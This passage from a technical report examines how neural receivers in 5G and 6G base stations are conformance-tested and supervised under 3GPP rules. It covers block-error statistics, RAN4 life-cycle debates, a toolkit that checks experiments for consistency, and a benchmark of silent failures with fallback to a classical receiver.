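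Engineers can also tune a classical receiver to the test, for instance by building its LMMSE filter from the statistics of TDLA30-10. That filter would average over too many subcarriers when the echoes were longer, so it would do badly in the field, but engineers could calculate the penalty in advance. They have no formula for a neural network's penalty, and a network has more freedom to fit the test's particular echoes. Drawing test conditions at random from a published range would make tuning to the test harder. RAN4's debate on generalisation, covered in the next section, is about how far to go in that direction.

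A network can also fail between the tested settings or beyond them. The table pairs each constellation with a single profile, so for one stream the tests cover four of the twelve possible combinations of four constellations and three profiles. None of these tests uses 64-QAM with long echoes or with a fast phone.

The tests also stay near the lowest SNR at which the receiver has to work. The highest value in the eight-antenna table is 13.7 dB, while Shafi and colleagues put the average SNR within a cell as high as 30 dB. This gap is harmless for a receiver that improves steadily as the signal gets stronger. But Hu and colleagues' network had errors unrelated to the SNR when it operated outside its training range. The neural receiver that Obeed and Jian simulated failed most clearly at high SNR when the delay spread exceeded 400 ns. The longest spread in the table is 300 ns, so a receiver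 with that weakness could pass every row. Both were research networks that did not take the conformance tests, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how common they would be in products.

The rule on mapping types is riskier for the same reason. A network learns to use pilots in the positions used in its training, and a later section describes a network that failed on a pilot pattern it was not trained on.

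The third problem is that the network can change after the test. A manufacturer tests a sample unit, and the result applies to the other units because they run the same algorithm. After site-specific fine-tuning, their weights differ. Nokia expects learned functions to be updated much more often than older algorithms, and says thoroughly testing every updated model before release is almost impossible. That judgement is about phones, which are far more numerous and varied than base stations. Whether an operator could retest its base stations depends on how low an error rate it needs to show.

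### How many blocks a test needs

If a receiver's true block error rate (BLER) is p, the probability that it decodes n independent blocks without error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so n error-free blocks establish with 95% confidence that the BLER is below about 3/n. Showing a BLER below 10% therefore takes about 30 error-free blocks, below 1% about 300, and below 0.001% about 300,000.

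In the default pattern of the 30 kHz tests, two of every ten slots carry only uplink data, which is one slot every 2.5 ms on average. At one block per slot, 300,000 blocks take 12.5 minutes. Testing each site's weights under 20 conditions would take an operator 4 hours and 10 minutes per site. Testing 1,000 sites one after another would take about 174 days, and any site that received new weights in the meantime would have to repeat its tests.

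This assumes that every receiver passes, which is optimistic. A receiver with a true BLER of exactly 1 in 100,000 would produce three errors on average in 300,000 blocks, and would have only a 5% chance of producing none and passing. It would need a BLER nearly 60 times lower than the target to have a 95% chance of passing. If the test allowed one error, it would need about 474,000 blocks to support the same bound.

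The specification's steps for uplink data do not set how many blocks to test. 3GPP's *G.1 Statistical testing of Performance Requirements with throughput* does so for phones. A phone passes a 70% throughput test if at most 66 of 184 transmissions fail, which is 36%, although the specified limit is 30%. The margin protects a phone exactly at the limit from failing by bad luck, while the test is designed to reject a phone that fails 41% of the time. For a BLER of 1%, at most 163 of 13,135 transmissions may fail.

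At a BLER of 1 in 100,000, the same ratio of failures would require about 13 million blocks, or 9 hours per condition. Testing the 20 conditions at 1,000 sites would then take almost 21 years on a single test bench.

The blocks are also not independent. When a phone moves slowly, the channel barely changes from one slot to the next, so a run of several thousand slots may contain only a few deep fades. 3GPP therefore sets a minimum duration for each phone test as well as a number of samples. On TDLA30-10, the slowest profile, the minimum is 75,000 active subframes of 1 ms each. It falls to 20,000 at a Doppler shift of 100 Hz and 10,000 at 400 Hz. These minimums determine the length of most of the phone tests.

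This weakens the 12.5-minute result. A channel with a Doppler shift of 10 Hz takes roughly a tenth of a second to change, so 12.5 minutes contain about 7,500 separate channel states. If a receiver fails in certain states and works in all others, a clean run shows only that the bad states make up less than about 0.04% of the total. This bound is 40 times weaker than the one the test was supposed to establish.

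With 100 test benches, an operator could cut the testing time from 174 days to less than two. A graphics processor may also simulate many slots faster than real time. Simulation would test the weights without the radio hardware, which is acceptable if the hardware has already passed with other weights and the update changes nothing else. Ordinary mobile data doesn't need a test that shows a first-attempt BLER of 1 in 100,000, because retransmissions deal with failures. Such a test is needed only for services that can't wait for a retransmission.

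Live traffic supplies blocks without extra effort, but it can't replace these tests because link adaptation holds the live block error rate (BLER) near 10% and the operator can't control which conditions occur.

### Comparing two receivers under the same conditions

A conformance test compares a receiver with a fixed limit. An operator deciding whether to replace its classical receiver also needs to know which of the two performs better, and the details of that comparison are easy to get wrong. Wiesmayr and colleagues reported that the receivers they compared used different decoders. In other comparisons, one receiver may, without anyone noticing, be given more pilots than another, or a script may leave failed packets out of the count.

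Naseri, Seif and colleagues (2026), in *NOEMA*, present a software toolkit that checks for such differences automatically. A researcher writes a scenario file that describes the experiment, including:

- the layout of data and pilots, the SNR and the channel;
- what information each receiver may use;
- which random numbers the receivers share;
- how to count failures.

NOEMA computes a digital fingerprint from this description and attaches it to the plan. At each later step, from capturing training data to drawing the final graph, it checks that the items still match the declared conditions. If the researcher deliberately changes the SNR, the plan gets a new fingerprint. NOEMA rejects attempts to combine results from incompatible plans. It also rejects a trained model if its file has changed or its inputs do not fit the experiment.

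NOEMA rejected all 31 inconsistencies that Naseri and colleagues planted to test it. If these were a random sample of the mistakes researchers make, the 3/n rule would put the share it misses below about 10%. But the people who wrote the checks also chose the mistakes, so the result shows that the software works as designed and is weak evidence about mistakes no one foresaw.

Naseri and colleagues compared a learned receiver with four conventional ones at recovering QPSK symbols after random phase errors, using the same data, noise and phase errors for each. They fixed the model, the main baseline and the criterion for success before generating the final results. Averaged over seven SNRs from −2 to 10 dB, the learned receiver had a bit error rate of 0.103, against 0.118 for the main baseline, which smooths the phase over five pilots. The learned receiver did better in all 140 paired cases.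 It could also use the data symbols, which the baseline could not, so the test compares two complete receivers and does not isolate the benefit of learning.

Naseri and colleagues disclose that, after the results were accessible, they found that the analysis software needed a repair. They report that the repair changed neither the stored results nor the statistical rule, and that they chose it without having looked at the effects. NOEMA makes the change visible, but they acknowledge that no one can independently verify what they had seen when they chose it.

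The more important gaps concern what the researcher declares. NOEMA leaves the training and the choice of model and baseline to the researcher. A comparison against a weak classical receiver would pass every check, and so would a network trained on the channel model used in the test. The phase-tracking study is a simulation that uses one model of the phase errors. The checks ensure that both receivers faced the declared conditions, but not that those conditions resemble a given site.

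For base stations, the most useful thing a test report could include may be a fingerprint of the exact weights tested. An operator could use it to check whether the report applied to the weights now running at a site. Each fine-tuning would change the weights, so the report would no longer apply, and the operator would need a new test or some other reason to trust the update.

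## How 3GPP tests and supervises learned functions

Since 2022, 3GPP has worked on supervising learned functions that may change after their laboratory tests, but almost entirely for functions that run in phones. A base station has to work with phones from many manufacturers without access to their internal workings. 3GPP has therefore had to decide how a phone reports that it has a learned function, who switches the function on and off, and who checks that it still works. A neural receiver in a base station raises similar questions, but 3GPP's answers may not apply to it.

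### From Release 18 to 6G

For Release 18 of its specifications, 3GPP studied learned functions on the radio link and recorded the results in a technical report, *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (TR 38.843). It placed the report under formal change control in December 2023. From early on, 3GPP expected to leave the models themselves to manufacturers.

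Release 19 turned part of the study into three features, which 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, the overall description of the 5G radio network, lists as follows:

- Beam management predicts which of a base station's directional beams will be strongest, using measurements of only some of them.
- CSI prediction runs in the phone. Channel state information (CSI) is the phone's report on the downlink channel, and it is often out of date by the time the base station uses it, so the phone forecasts the channel instead.
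- Positioning estimates where the phone is.

The tests for these features took longer to finish than the features themselves. In September 2025, 3GPP's draft *Status Report to TSG* (2025) listed the performance requirements as 25% complete, with a March 2026 deadline. In February 2026, RAN4, the working group that sets radio performance requirements, still had the test frameworks for all three features on its agenda, according to 3GPP's *Topic summary for [116][131] NR_AIML_air_part1* (2026).

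Release 20 adds a model split between the phone and the base station. 3GPP approved that work in June 2025, according to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025). The 6G study runs in parallel. RAN4 agreed to choose its main uses of AI by March 2026 and to finish its framework for testing and supervising them by mid-2027.

RAN4's meeting summaries list both the group's agreements and proposals from single companies. Only the agreements are decisions, and many of them just commit the group to further study.

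### What a test should show

3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025) collects RAN4's agreements up to August 2025. One is that a phone should not be able to pass a test and then perform poorly in the field. RAN4 left open whether each test should check that a particular model or function runs properly, or that it delivers a minimum gain in one fixed scenario. Apple proposed concentrating on the minimum gain, according to 3GPP's *Topic summary for [114bis][127] NR_AIML_air_part2* (2025).

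RAN4 described a separate goal for generalisation tests, which is to check that the phone reaches a minimum performance in named scenarios and that its performance does not fall significantly in others. RAN4 has not defined "significantly". Its baseline method is to run several tests with different channels while the phone keeps the same configuration. The channel model and SNR stay fixed during each test.

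RAN4 lists eight things that tests of learned functions might vary, including the base station's antennas, the phone's speed, the carrier frequency and the SNR. Testing every combination of just two values for each would take 256 tests. The agreed guideline is at least one test per phone capability.

3GPP's *Topic Summary for [117][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025) records three tests for CSI prediction that RAN4 agreed on in November 2025. All three use a Doppler shift of 20 Hz, which corresponds to walking pace at 3.5 GHz. Two use the short echoes of profile TDLA30, and the third uses the longer echoes of TDLC300 to check generalisation.

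The channel is easy to predict at walking pace. In Huawei's simulations, the match between the predicted and true channels, where 1 is perfect, was 0.999 at a Doppler shift of 20 Hz and 0.867 at 50 Hz. The Chinese phone maker vivo, apparently using the same scale, found 0.99 at 20 Hz and 0.30 at 100 Hz, or about 9 m/s. Training on a mixture of speeds did not help at 100 Hz, so the channel was probably hard to predict at that speed. Testing at higher speeds might therefore show little about how well a model generalises, but it could show whether the phone and the base station detect that prediction has stopped working.

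The third test also uses a setting that favors prediction. Ericsson had simulated TDLC300 for phones with two and four receive antennas, on bands where uplink and downlink use separate frequencies and on bands where they share a frequency at different times. Prediction beat the conventional report only with two antennas and separate frequencies, and RAN4 chose that combination for the test.

RAN4 then agreed to base the requirement on the worst result companies had submitted, including outliers, as long as that result was no worse than the non-AI method. In Apple's simulations, prediction raised throughput by more than 20% over conventional feedback in the two-antenna case, but a phone could lose much of that gain and still meet the requirement.

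The older requirements could also set a minimum. Where a learned function enhances an existing one, RAN4 agreed to take the existing performance as the baseline. But the older limits cover only the conditions in the older tests. For other conditions within the expected range of operation, RAN4 recorded only that it may need to study what the baseline should be. Until it settles this, a learned function could match the old method in the tested conditions, do worse in others and still conform.

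Channel profiles are another difficulty. RAN4 agreed to start from synthetic channels and to consider field data for each use case separately. Beam prediction depends on the directions of the echoes, which the TDL profiles do not specify in detail. The richer CDL profiles give each group of echoes a direction, but a test chamber has only a few transmitters to imitate them. Apple proposed using six fixed groups to check that the chamber works, and randomised versions to measure performance. Nokia warned that a profile with groups removed could represent a different environment, or no real environment at all.

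The tester also needs to know which beam was actually strongest. Xiaomi pointed out that a phone can easily cheat to pass if it reports its prediction first and its own measurement later. Qualcomm added that a phone might pass some tests without measuring anything, unless the tester randomises its beams. These were observations by individual companies, and no remedy was agreed. An uplink receiver test is less exposed to this problem because the tester chooses the transmitted data.

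### Testing one half of a two-sided model

In Release 20's CSI compression, a network in the phone (the encoder) compresses the CSI into a short message, and a network in the base station (the decoder) reconstructs it. To test a phone, the laboratory needs a decoder, and one that is poorly matched to the encoder could make a good encoder fail. RAN4 considered four sources for the decoder: the phone's maker, a base station maker, a complete specification in the standard, and the test equipment maker working from a partial specification.

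A phone maker would presumably supply a decoder that suits its own encoder, so a test with that decoder would be weak evidence of how the encoder works with the decoders in real networks. RAN4 studied the last two options in detail. Companies simulated channels under the same written assumptions, trained encoders and decoders on them, and compared how closely the reconstructed CSI matched the original.

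When companies trained encoders to work with decoders that others had trained on their own data, scores varied by as much as 30–50%. RAN4 then pooled data from five companies and used the pool to train a common decoder, with these results:

| Data used to train the encoder | Data used to test it | Spread around the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Pooled | −2% to +1.4% |
| Company's own | Pooled | about ±4% |
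| Company's own | Company's own | −40% to +13% |

Without outliers, the last spread shrinks to between −8% and +5%. RAN4 concluded that the test equipment maker could build the decoder if the standard fully specifies its structure and everyone uses the same dataset. The study measured only whether the companies' scores agreed, not whether they were good.

The companies all followed the same simulation assumptions for CSI compression, yet their datasets differed enough to change the results. For a neural receiver too, knowing that it was "trained on 3GPP's city model" is therefore not enough to determine what it learned, and an operator would need the dataset itself to reproduce the training.

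A draft that 3GPP (2026) discussed in May 2026 sets out a common training dataset that combines simulated city, suburban and rural cells with three link-level profiles, TDLA30-10, TDLB100-400 and TDLC300-100, which also appear in the base station's uplink tests. According to a spreadsheet attached to the draft, the baseline encoder has about 278,000 trained parameters. The draft leaves the choice of channels for the pass limits to a later discussion. If RAN4 reuses the training profiles there, the test will again favour networks trained on the test conditions.

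### The life cycle, step by step

Life cycle management is 3GPP's term for supervising a learned function from data collection to withdrawal. The base station supervises a "functionality", which 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025) defines as a configuration for running inference. The base station does not need information about which weights the phone uses under that configuration.

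1. **Data collection.** For beam management, 3GPP lets the base station have phones log measurements and send them in to train a model on the network's side. For models in phones, 3GPP lets the base station decide whether a phone may ask for suitable training signals. RAN4 will set no requirements on training data unless 3GPP defines a procedure for collecting it.

2. **Activation.** The phone tells the base station, on request, which functionalities it supports. The base station sends a configuration, sometimes with an identifier that represents conditions on the network's side. The phone compares these conditions with its models and reports which functionalities it is ready to run. Under 3GPP's rules it then starts periodic reports by itself, and waits for a command before sending other kinds.

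3. **Monitoring.** The base station starts the monitoring and decides what to do about the results. The phone supplies either raw measurements or calculated scores. For CSI prediction, it reports two scores: how well its forecast matched the true channel, and how well its last ordinary measurement would have matched. If the second is higher, the forecast did harm.

4. **Switching.** Ericsson proposed defining this as a single message that deactivates one functionality and activates another.

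5. **Deactivation.** Conditions may change so that an active functionality no longer suits them. The phone reports this but does not switch the functionality off. The base station should then do so. Until its command arrives, the phone can go on using a model that it has itself found unsuitable.

6. **Return to the non-AI method.** Ericsson proposed calling it fallback when the base station has deactivated a functionality and no relevant one remains active. Qualcomm pointed out that the base station may then have to configure further measurements before ordinary beam selection can resume, so it is unclear when the return is complete.

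Before the Release 19 test work began, Nokia's specialists expected limits on how quickly a phone activates or switches a functionality, and on how long it may take to identify a problem and correct it. In October 2025 RAN4 agreed to set no limits on activation or monitoring delay for CSI prediction. The position on delays and accuracy in the 2025 documents was as follows:

| Function | Accuracy | Delays |
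|---|---|---|
| CSI prediction | Agreed: relative throughput as the baseline measure. Open: accuracy of the monitoring scores | Agreed: no activation or monitoring limit |
| Beam management | Candidates: error in predicted signal strength; whether the chosen beam is within a set margin of the best | Ericsson proposed considering activation and deactivation limits; Qualcomm opposed a deactivation limit |
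| Positioning | Candidates: position error; error in the channel or arrival-time estimate | Ericsson saw no need for a fallback limit in the phone-based case |

How to test monitoring scores is still an open question, and the ratio between two scores can mislead. If the forecast scores 0.2 and the old measurement 0.1, the ratio is 2, although both are nearly useless. Qualcomm raised this problem and also noted that test equipment cannot truly estimate how accurate the phone's scores are. Apple and Nokia proposed having the phone repeat its report in an unchanging environment and checking that the values stay close together. That would catch an erratic monitor, but a phone that reported the same wrong value every time would pass. Ericsson's proposal seems better because it would test the monitor both where prediction works and where it fails, which would show whether the monitor can detect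 a failure.

### Validation after an update

RAN4 distinguishes problems in the field caused by changes to the model from those caused by conditions drifting away from its training data. For a changed model, it said that a laboratory could test the new version before activation, or the network could activate it and monitor the results. RAN4 gave priority to monitoring, recording in August 2025 that reliable and testable monitoring could be established "for all cases". Three months later, it was still debating how to test the monitoring scores for CSI prediction. Ericsson had also doubted whether monitoring could usefully identify the behaviour of an individual model.

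In November 2025, RAN4 agreed on a table of three testing stages for 6G, which 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [118][107] 6G AI* (2026) reproduces: the ordinary conformance test before a phone goes on sale, a test after sale but before activation, and a check after activation. Only the first is existing practice, and RAN4 left the other two for further study.

In February 2026, companies disagreed widely about testing updated models before activation. Qualcomm and the Chinese manufacturer CATT saw no need for a test. Samsung would have allowed it in the phone maker's own laboratory, but ZTE wanted it in a testing laboratory. Apple proposed "shadow mode", in which the updated model runs beside the active one before anyone relies on it.

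A dispute over what counts as an update matters most for site-specific fine-tuning. In April 2025 the Korea Testing Laboratory proposed full testing for a model retrained from scratch, but only a limited test of the functionality's configuration after fine-tuning, which keeps the network's structure and adjusts some of its weights. Site-specific fine-tuning would probably get only the limited test, yet it can make a receiver worse even at the site it is tuned for, as in the Munich simulations. Ericsson's suggestion to separate "major" from "minor" changes has the same weakness unless someone measures the effect of the change.

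### Whether the rules reach a base station's receiver

Almost none of 3GPP's 5G testing and supervision of learned functions applies to a neural receiver in a base station. Release 19's three features do not include uplink data reception. When a Release 19 model runs in the base station, 3GPP leaves monitoring to the base station, which does not tell the phone its decisions. For positioning, 3GPP also places training inside the base station. 3GPP's principles for a related group of functions, in which base stations exchange predictions and measurements, put AI algorithms and models outside its scope.

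TelecomTV's *Overview of AI/ML related Work in 3GPP* reprints 3GPP's account of a talk by Juan Montojo of Qualcomm, who leads the work on the radio link. According to that account, vendors already use AI in signal processing "as an implementation choice", and 3GPP has no plans to specify models. A neural receiver in a 5G base station is therefore subject only to the ordinary uplink tests. This exemption is implicit in what the rules cover.

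There are good reasons to leave this as it is. A 5G phone sends the same signal whichever receiver the base station uses, so two companies' products can work together without a new standard. In February 2026 Huawei, vivo and Nokia all said they saw no interoperability issue with models that run on one side only. Ericsson's *Solving standardization challenges in AI-driven networks* similarly favours freedom to innovate, with standards where different networks have to work together. The base station also does not need 3GPP's signalling, because the manufacturer can see its own receiver's soft bits and the CRC result of every block, and can switch back to a classical receiver without sending the phone a message.

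The case for adding rules starts with the operator. If the manufacturer trains, updates and monitors the receiver, the operator depends on the manufacturer's own evidence and has no common measure for comparing suppliers. A large operator can demand test results in its contracts, but a small one may lack the bargaining power. RAN4 has also accepted, for phones, that passing a test before sale may not cover a model that changes afterwards. The same reasoning applies to receivers, where errors matter more because every bit passes through them.

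The lack of an interoperability problem is a good reason not to standardise activation messages for a 5G receiver, but it does not justify letting a manufacturer replace the weights without repeating the uplink tests. A rule requiring those tests to be repeated would need no new signalling and would leave the design of the neural network to the manufacturer, though it would not fix the gaps in the tests.

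In 6G, the interoperability argument may fail. RAN1, the working group for the physical layer, is considering an AI receiver that needs fewer pilots, among other uses. *Updates on observation for 6GR AI/ML use cases identification/categorization* (2025), a 3GPP draft from November 2025, contains preliminary observations rather than decisions. By then, 25 companies or groups had reported on sparser pilots, 12 on pilots added on top of the data and nine on sending no pilots. The draft lists new RAN4 requirements for demodulation and life cycle signalling as possible consequences, including for models on the network's side.

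If phones sent fewer pilots, their signal would depend on the receiver's capabilities. Ericsson's *AI-powered receivers boost spectral efficiency in adverse radio conditions* reports simulations in which an AI receiver with fewer pilots delivered about 5% more throughput at high SNR than an ideal receiver with ordinary pilots. If the AI receiver failed, a classical receiver would have to work with the sparse pilots or ask the phone to send more. That request would take a message and some time, so the standard would need to limit the fallback delay. 3GPP's mandate for the 6G study also requires that the system can operate without AI, which suggests that phones will need a pilot arrangement a classical receiver can use.

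RAN4 has agreed to study generalisation for learned functions in base stations as well as phones, starting no earlier than the second quarter of 2026. At its February 2026 meeting, six companies supported a learned function in the base station that corrects distortion from a phone's amplifier, six were neutral or wanted more study, and Qualcomm opposed it. At the same meeting, the Korea Testing Laboratory proposed studying field validation as a minimum condition for the AI receiver with fewer pilots. The moderator recommended postponing this and the other proposals about specific uses.

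## Silent failure and fallback to a classical receiver

A manufacturer can keep a classical receiver beside the neural one so that the base station can switch to it if the neural one fails. 3GPP's life cycle management does not cover the decision to switch, which the base station makes internally. The fallback helps only if the base station detects the failure and the classical receiver works in the conditions where the neural one failed. Detecting the failure is difficult because the base station has little to compare the neural receiver's output with.

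### Failures the base station can and cannot see

Elnashar (2026), in *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?*, separates failures by what they leave visible in the network's output.

In a hard failure, the network produces nothing usable. The public DeepRx model that Elnashar tested has four outputs for each resource element, one for each bit of 16-QAM. 64-QAM needs six, so the software stops with a dimension error when given a 64-QAM signal, and the base station can switch receivers at once.

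In a silent failure, the neural receiver's block error rate (BLER) is far worse than the classical receiver's, but its output has the right shape, no invalid numbers and soft bits of the usual magnitude. Checks on these properties therefore do not detect the failure.

Benign underperformance is a milder failure, in which the link still works but the neural receiver does somewhat worse than the classical one would. The term understates the harm. If the neural receiver needs 2 dB more SNR, the phone has to transmit with 58% more power to keep the same BLER, and a phone at the edge of a cell may have no power to spare.

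A silent failure is silent only until the decoder has run and the CRC fails, which still leaves the cause open.

### One public network in 16 scenarios

The network comes from *AI-Native Fully Convolutional Receiver*, an example for MathWorks' 5G simulation software, and has 1.23 million weights. MathWorks trained it on 16-QAM signals with one or two pilot symbols per slot, delay spreads of 10 to 300 ns and Doppler shifts of up to 500 Hz, which corresponds to a speed of about 43 m/s at the 3.5 GHz carrier frequency. Such a set of ranges is called the training envelope.

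Elnashar used the weights as supplied. His baseline scenario has a nearly stationary phone (5 Hz), a delay spread of 300 ns, 16-QAM and two pilot symbols. Each of the other 15 scenarios changes one of these settings or the channel model. He simulated 200 slots at each of 11 SNRs from −2 to 18 dB, without retransmissions, for a phone with one antenna and a base station with two. The table gives the SNR in decibels each receiver needed to reach a BLER of 10%.

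| Scenario | Perfect channel knowledge | Classical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Delay spread 30 ns | 12.3 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Delay spread 100 ns | 10.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| Doppler shift 200 Hz | 11.6 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Doppler shift 500 Hz | 12.4 | Not reached | 12.4 |
| QPSK | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Three pilot symbols | 6.3 | 6.4 | Not reached |

The neural and classical receivers were within 0.1 dB of each other in ten scenarios: the baseline and the nine left out of the table. The neural receiver was 0.9 to 2.0 dB better in three scenarios and about 2 dB worse with QPSK. At 500 Hz, the classical receiver never reached a BLER of 10%, while the neural receiver matched the receiver with perfect channel knowledge.

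The silent failure occurred with three pilot symbols, a pattern that the 5G standard allows and that gives a receiver more information about the channel than the patterns in the network's training data. The network lost every block at every SNR from 4 dB upward, while the classical receiver lost none at 8 dB. The magnitudes of the network's soft bits looked normal.

The figures are less precise than Elnashar's standard error of about 0.3 dB suggests, because he simulated SNRs only every 2 dB and interpolated between them. Nearly all the results lie 0.2 to 0.5 dB above an even number of decibels. Interpolation would give this pattern if a receiver lost many blocks at one simulated SNR and none at the next. In that case, the gains of 1.9 and 2.0 dB are one step of the grid, and the true gains could be anywhere from slightly above zero to almost 4 dB. Receivers that appear tied could differ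 by up to 2 dB.

The classical receiver was also simple, using least-squares estimates and linear interpolation between pilots. It fell behind the network at delay spreads of 30 and 100 ns, where the channel varies little across frequency and an LMMSE estimator could average many pilots. Some of the network's advantage there would probably disappear against a better baseline.

Operating outside the training envelope did not always cause a failure. At a delay spread of 1,000 ns, more than three times the training limit, the network in the benchmark tied with the classical receiver. The Huawei network described earlier did badly at only 400 ns, so engineers can't infer one network's tolerance from another's.

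### Running both receivers and choosing between them

Elnashar proposes a design called detect-and-rollback, which works on each slot as follows:

1. The neural and classical receivers both process the received grid. Each produces a soft bit for every coded bit, 16,224 of them in the baseline.
2. A detector compares the two sets of soft bits.
3. The base station sends one complete set, unchanged, to the decoder.

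Elnashar tested two detectors. One counts the bits on which the receivers disagree:

d = (number of bits whose soft bits have opposite signs) / (number of bits)

The base station keeps the neural output if d, the fraction of bits on which the neural and classical outputs disagree, is at most a threshold τ. Otherwise it falls back to the classical output. Elnashar set τ to 0.05, which allows up to 811 disagreements among 16,224 bits.

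The other detector counts each bit on which the two receivers disagree as a vote for the more confident receiver. Their soft bits have different scales, so the detector first divides each receiver's values by that receiver's median magnitude. Suppose the median is 4 for the classical receiver and 2 for the neural one, and that on one bit the classical value is −6 and the neural value is +4. After division the magnitudes are 1.5 and 2, so this bit is a vote for the neural receiver. The base station keeps the neural output if the neural receiver wins more than half of the votes.

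With three pilot symbols, the disagreement detector chose the classical output on 84% to 100% of slots between 8 and 18 dB, depending on the SNR. The combined receiver reached a BLER of 10% at 6.4 dB, the same as the classical receiver alone, but that is only the lowest SNR at which its BLER fell to 10%. At the SNR where the detector chose the classical output on 84% of slots, it kept the neural output on the other 16%, and the neural receiver was losing every block. The combined receiver must therefore have lost at least 16% of its blocks at that SNR, where the classical receiver alone would have lost almost none.

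At 500 Hz the same detector made reception worse. The classical receiver was losing about 95% of blocks and the network was working, but the two disagreed so often that the base station discarded the network's good output on many slots. Even at 18 dB it did so on 18% of slots, which alone lost about 17% of all blocks. The combined receiver never got its block error rate down to 10%.

Elnashar then varied the threshold:

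| Threshold τ | Three pilot symbols (neural receiver wrong) | 500 Hz (classical receiver wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.05 | 10% BLER at 6.4 dB | Never reaches 10% |
| 0.10 | Partial recovery | Partial recovery |
| 0.20 or 0.50 | Never reaches 10% | 10% BLER at 12.4 dB |

None of the five thresholds handles both cases, and other thresholds are unlikely to, because swapping the two receivers leaves d unchanged. A high d can therefore show that one of them is wrong but not which one. Rolling back when d is high assumes that the classical receiver is right whenever the two disagree, which is true in the pilot case but not at 500 Hz.

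The confidence vote can favour either receiver. At 500 Hz it reached a BLER of 10% at 12.4 dB, within 0.06 dB of the network. With three pilot symbols it recovered only partly, because the network was confident in many of its wrong bits. Elnashar attributes the success at 500 Hz to the classical receiver's soft bits being small once it had lost the channel. This can't be the whole explanation, because dividing the soft bits by their median cancels any uniform shrinkage. The vote compares how sure each receiver is of the disputed bits relative to its other bits.

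Combining the detectors did not help. The pair behaved like the confidence vote alone when either detector could accept the neural output, and like the disagreement detector alone when both had to accept it. Engineers could also set thresholds by conformal prediction, which a later section explains, but a better threshold does not make d less symmetric.

### What the two propositions establish

Elnashar supports the design with two short proofs, which he presents as design justifications rather than deep mathematics.

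According to the "bounded output" proposition, no soft bit in the combined output is larger in magnitude than the largest one the two receivers produced. This is true because the output is always an unmodified copy of one receiver's soft bits. But it does not limit errors, since a silent failure consists of soft bits with the wrong sign and ordinary magnitudes, which satisfy the bound.

Elnashar adds that the design introduces no failure modes beyond those of the two receivers. On any single slot that is correct, but the combined failure rate can still be higher than either receiver's own. Suppose each receiver loses 10% of blocks, never the same ones. A detector that always chose wrongly would lose 20%. In general, for any detector,

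P(both receivers fail) ≤ BLER of the combined receiver ≤ P(at least one fails)

This bound applies to lost blocks, but it is often too wide to be useful. In the pilot case at high SNR, the classical receiver almost never fails and the neural one always does, so the bound runs from about 0% to 100%. Where the loss rate falls in that range depends on the detector, whose performance is unproven.

The other proposition concerns a design in which the base station adds a small correction to each of the network's soft bits instead of switching. A correction of at most Δ cannot flip a soft bit that has the wrong sign and a size greater than Δ. The corrected bit error rate therefore cannot fall below the share of such confidently wrong bits. With Δ = ln 4, or odds of four to one, Elnashar measured this share at about 7% at high SNR in the pilot case.

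The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to bits before decoding, and the decoder's purpose is to repair wrong bits. On a channel with Gaussian noise, a code with this much redundancy could in theory tolerate errors in about 10% of bits if the confidences were accurate. A correction that left the signs unchanged but reduced the confidence of the wrong bits might therefore save the block. The proposition shows that small corrections cannot repair every sign, but it does not establish how many blocks such corrections could save.

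### Looking up the settings

The base station knows a phone's pilot pattern, constellation and code rate before the signal arrives. Under ETSI's *TS 138 214 V18.5.0* (2025), which republishes a 3GPP specification, the network can configure a phone to send up to three additional pilot symbols after the initial one, and the phone must follow that configuration. The phone takes its constellation and code rate from a field in the scheduling message that the base station sends, according to 3GPP's *TS 38.214 V19.1.0* (2025). Elnashar motivates the detector partly by stating that the base station does not control which pilot pattern a phone uses, which contradicts the specifications.

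It can therefore compare them with the network's training envelope and choose a receiver in advance:

| Condition | How the base station knows it | Range in MathWorks' training | Result outside or at the edge of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot symbols per slot | It sets them | 1 or 2 | Every block lost with 3 |
| Constellation | It sets it | 16-QAM | QPSK about 2 dB worse; 64-QAM unusable |
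| Delay spread | It must estimate it | 10–300 ns | Tie at 1,000 ns |
| Doppler shift | It must estimate it | 0–500 Hz | Works at 500 Hz |

A suitable rule would be to use the neural receiver only for 16-QAM with one or two pilot symbols, the settings MathWorks lists for training. In all 16 scenarios, this rule selects the better receiver or one within 0.1 dB of it, without using a detector or running both receivers. Elnashar's disagreement detector failed at 500 Hz and, with QPSK, kept the neural receiver despite its 2 dB loss, because the two receivers agreed on most of the bits there.

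The list has to record what the network was trained on, which can differ from what its supplier permits. MathWorks trained the network only on 16-QAM but offers QPSK as a valid test setting, so an operator who copied the permitted settings would have missed the QPSK loss. The list also has to be checked for every transmission. When the base station uses its simplest scheduling message without frequency hopping, the phone assumes two additional pilot symbols for all but very short transmissions, whatever the operator has configured for normal traffic. In a full slot, this gives the three-symbol pattern on which this network fails. A safe lookup would send any transmission whose combination of settings is not on the list to the classical receiver.

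Such a rule is easy to test because a laboratory can run all 32 combinations of the four pilot settings, two arrangements of pilots across subcarriers and four constellations.

The lookup can't catch failures caused by the channel. None of the 16 scenarios includes such a failure, so the benchmark gives no evidence of how common they are. The Huawei network failed as the delay spread grew, even though its settings stayed the same. The base station would have to estimate such conditions from the pilots. A long delay spread weakens the correlation between subcarriers, and fast movement weakens the correlation between symbols. These estimates are noisy, and with few pilot symbols in a slot, the base station may need several slots to measure speed. Interference and amplifier distortion are even harder to express as a number with a known safe range.

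*ARCHES* (Neasamoni Santhi, Villa et al., 2026) switches between a learned channel estimator and a classical one on a live 5G testbed, leaving the rest of the receiver unchanged. A small program inside the base station collects measurements from several parts of the system and chooses an estimator. The loop takes about 140 microseconds, and the choice takes effect at the next slot. A one-slot delay matters little for user speed or delay spread, which change over many slots, but a switch that works this way cannot recover the slot in which it detects the problem.

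Neasamoni Santhi and colleagues propose using the classical estimator in good conditions, mainly to save energy. In those conditions, the learned estimator raised throughput by only about 5% and drew 15.8 W more on the graphics processor. The base station gets the full power saving only if it runs just the selected estimator, so it can't also compare the two on every slot.

### Deciding after decoding

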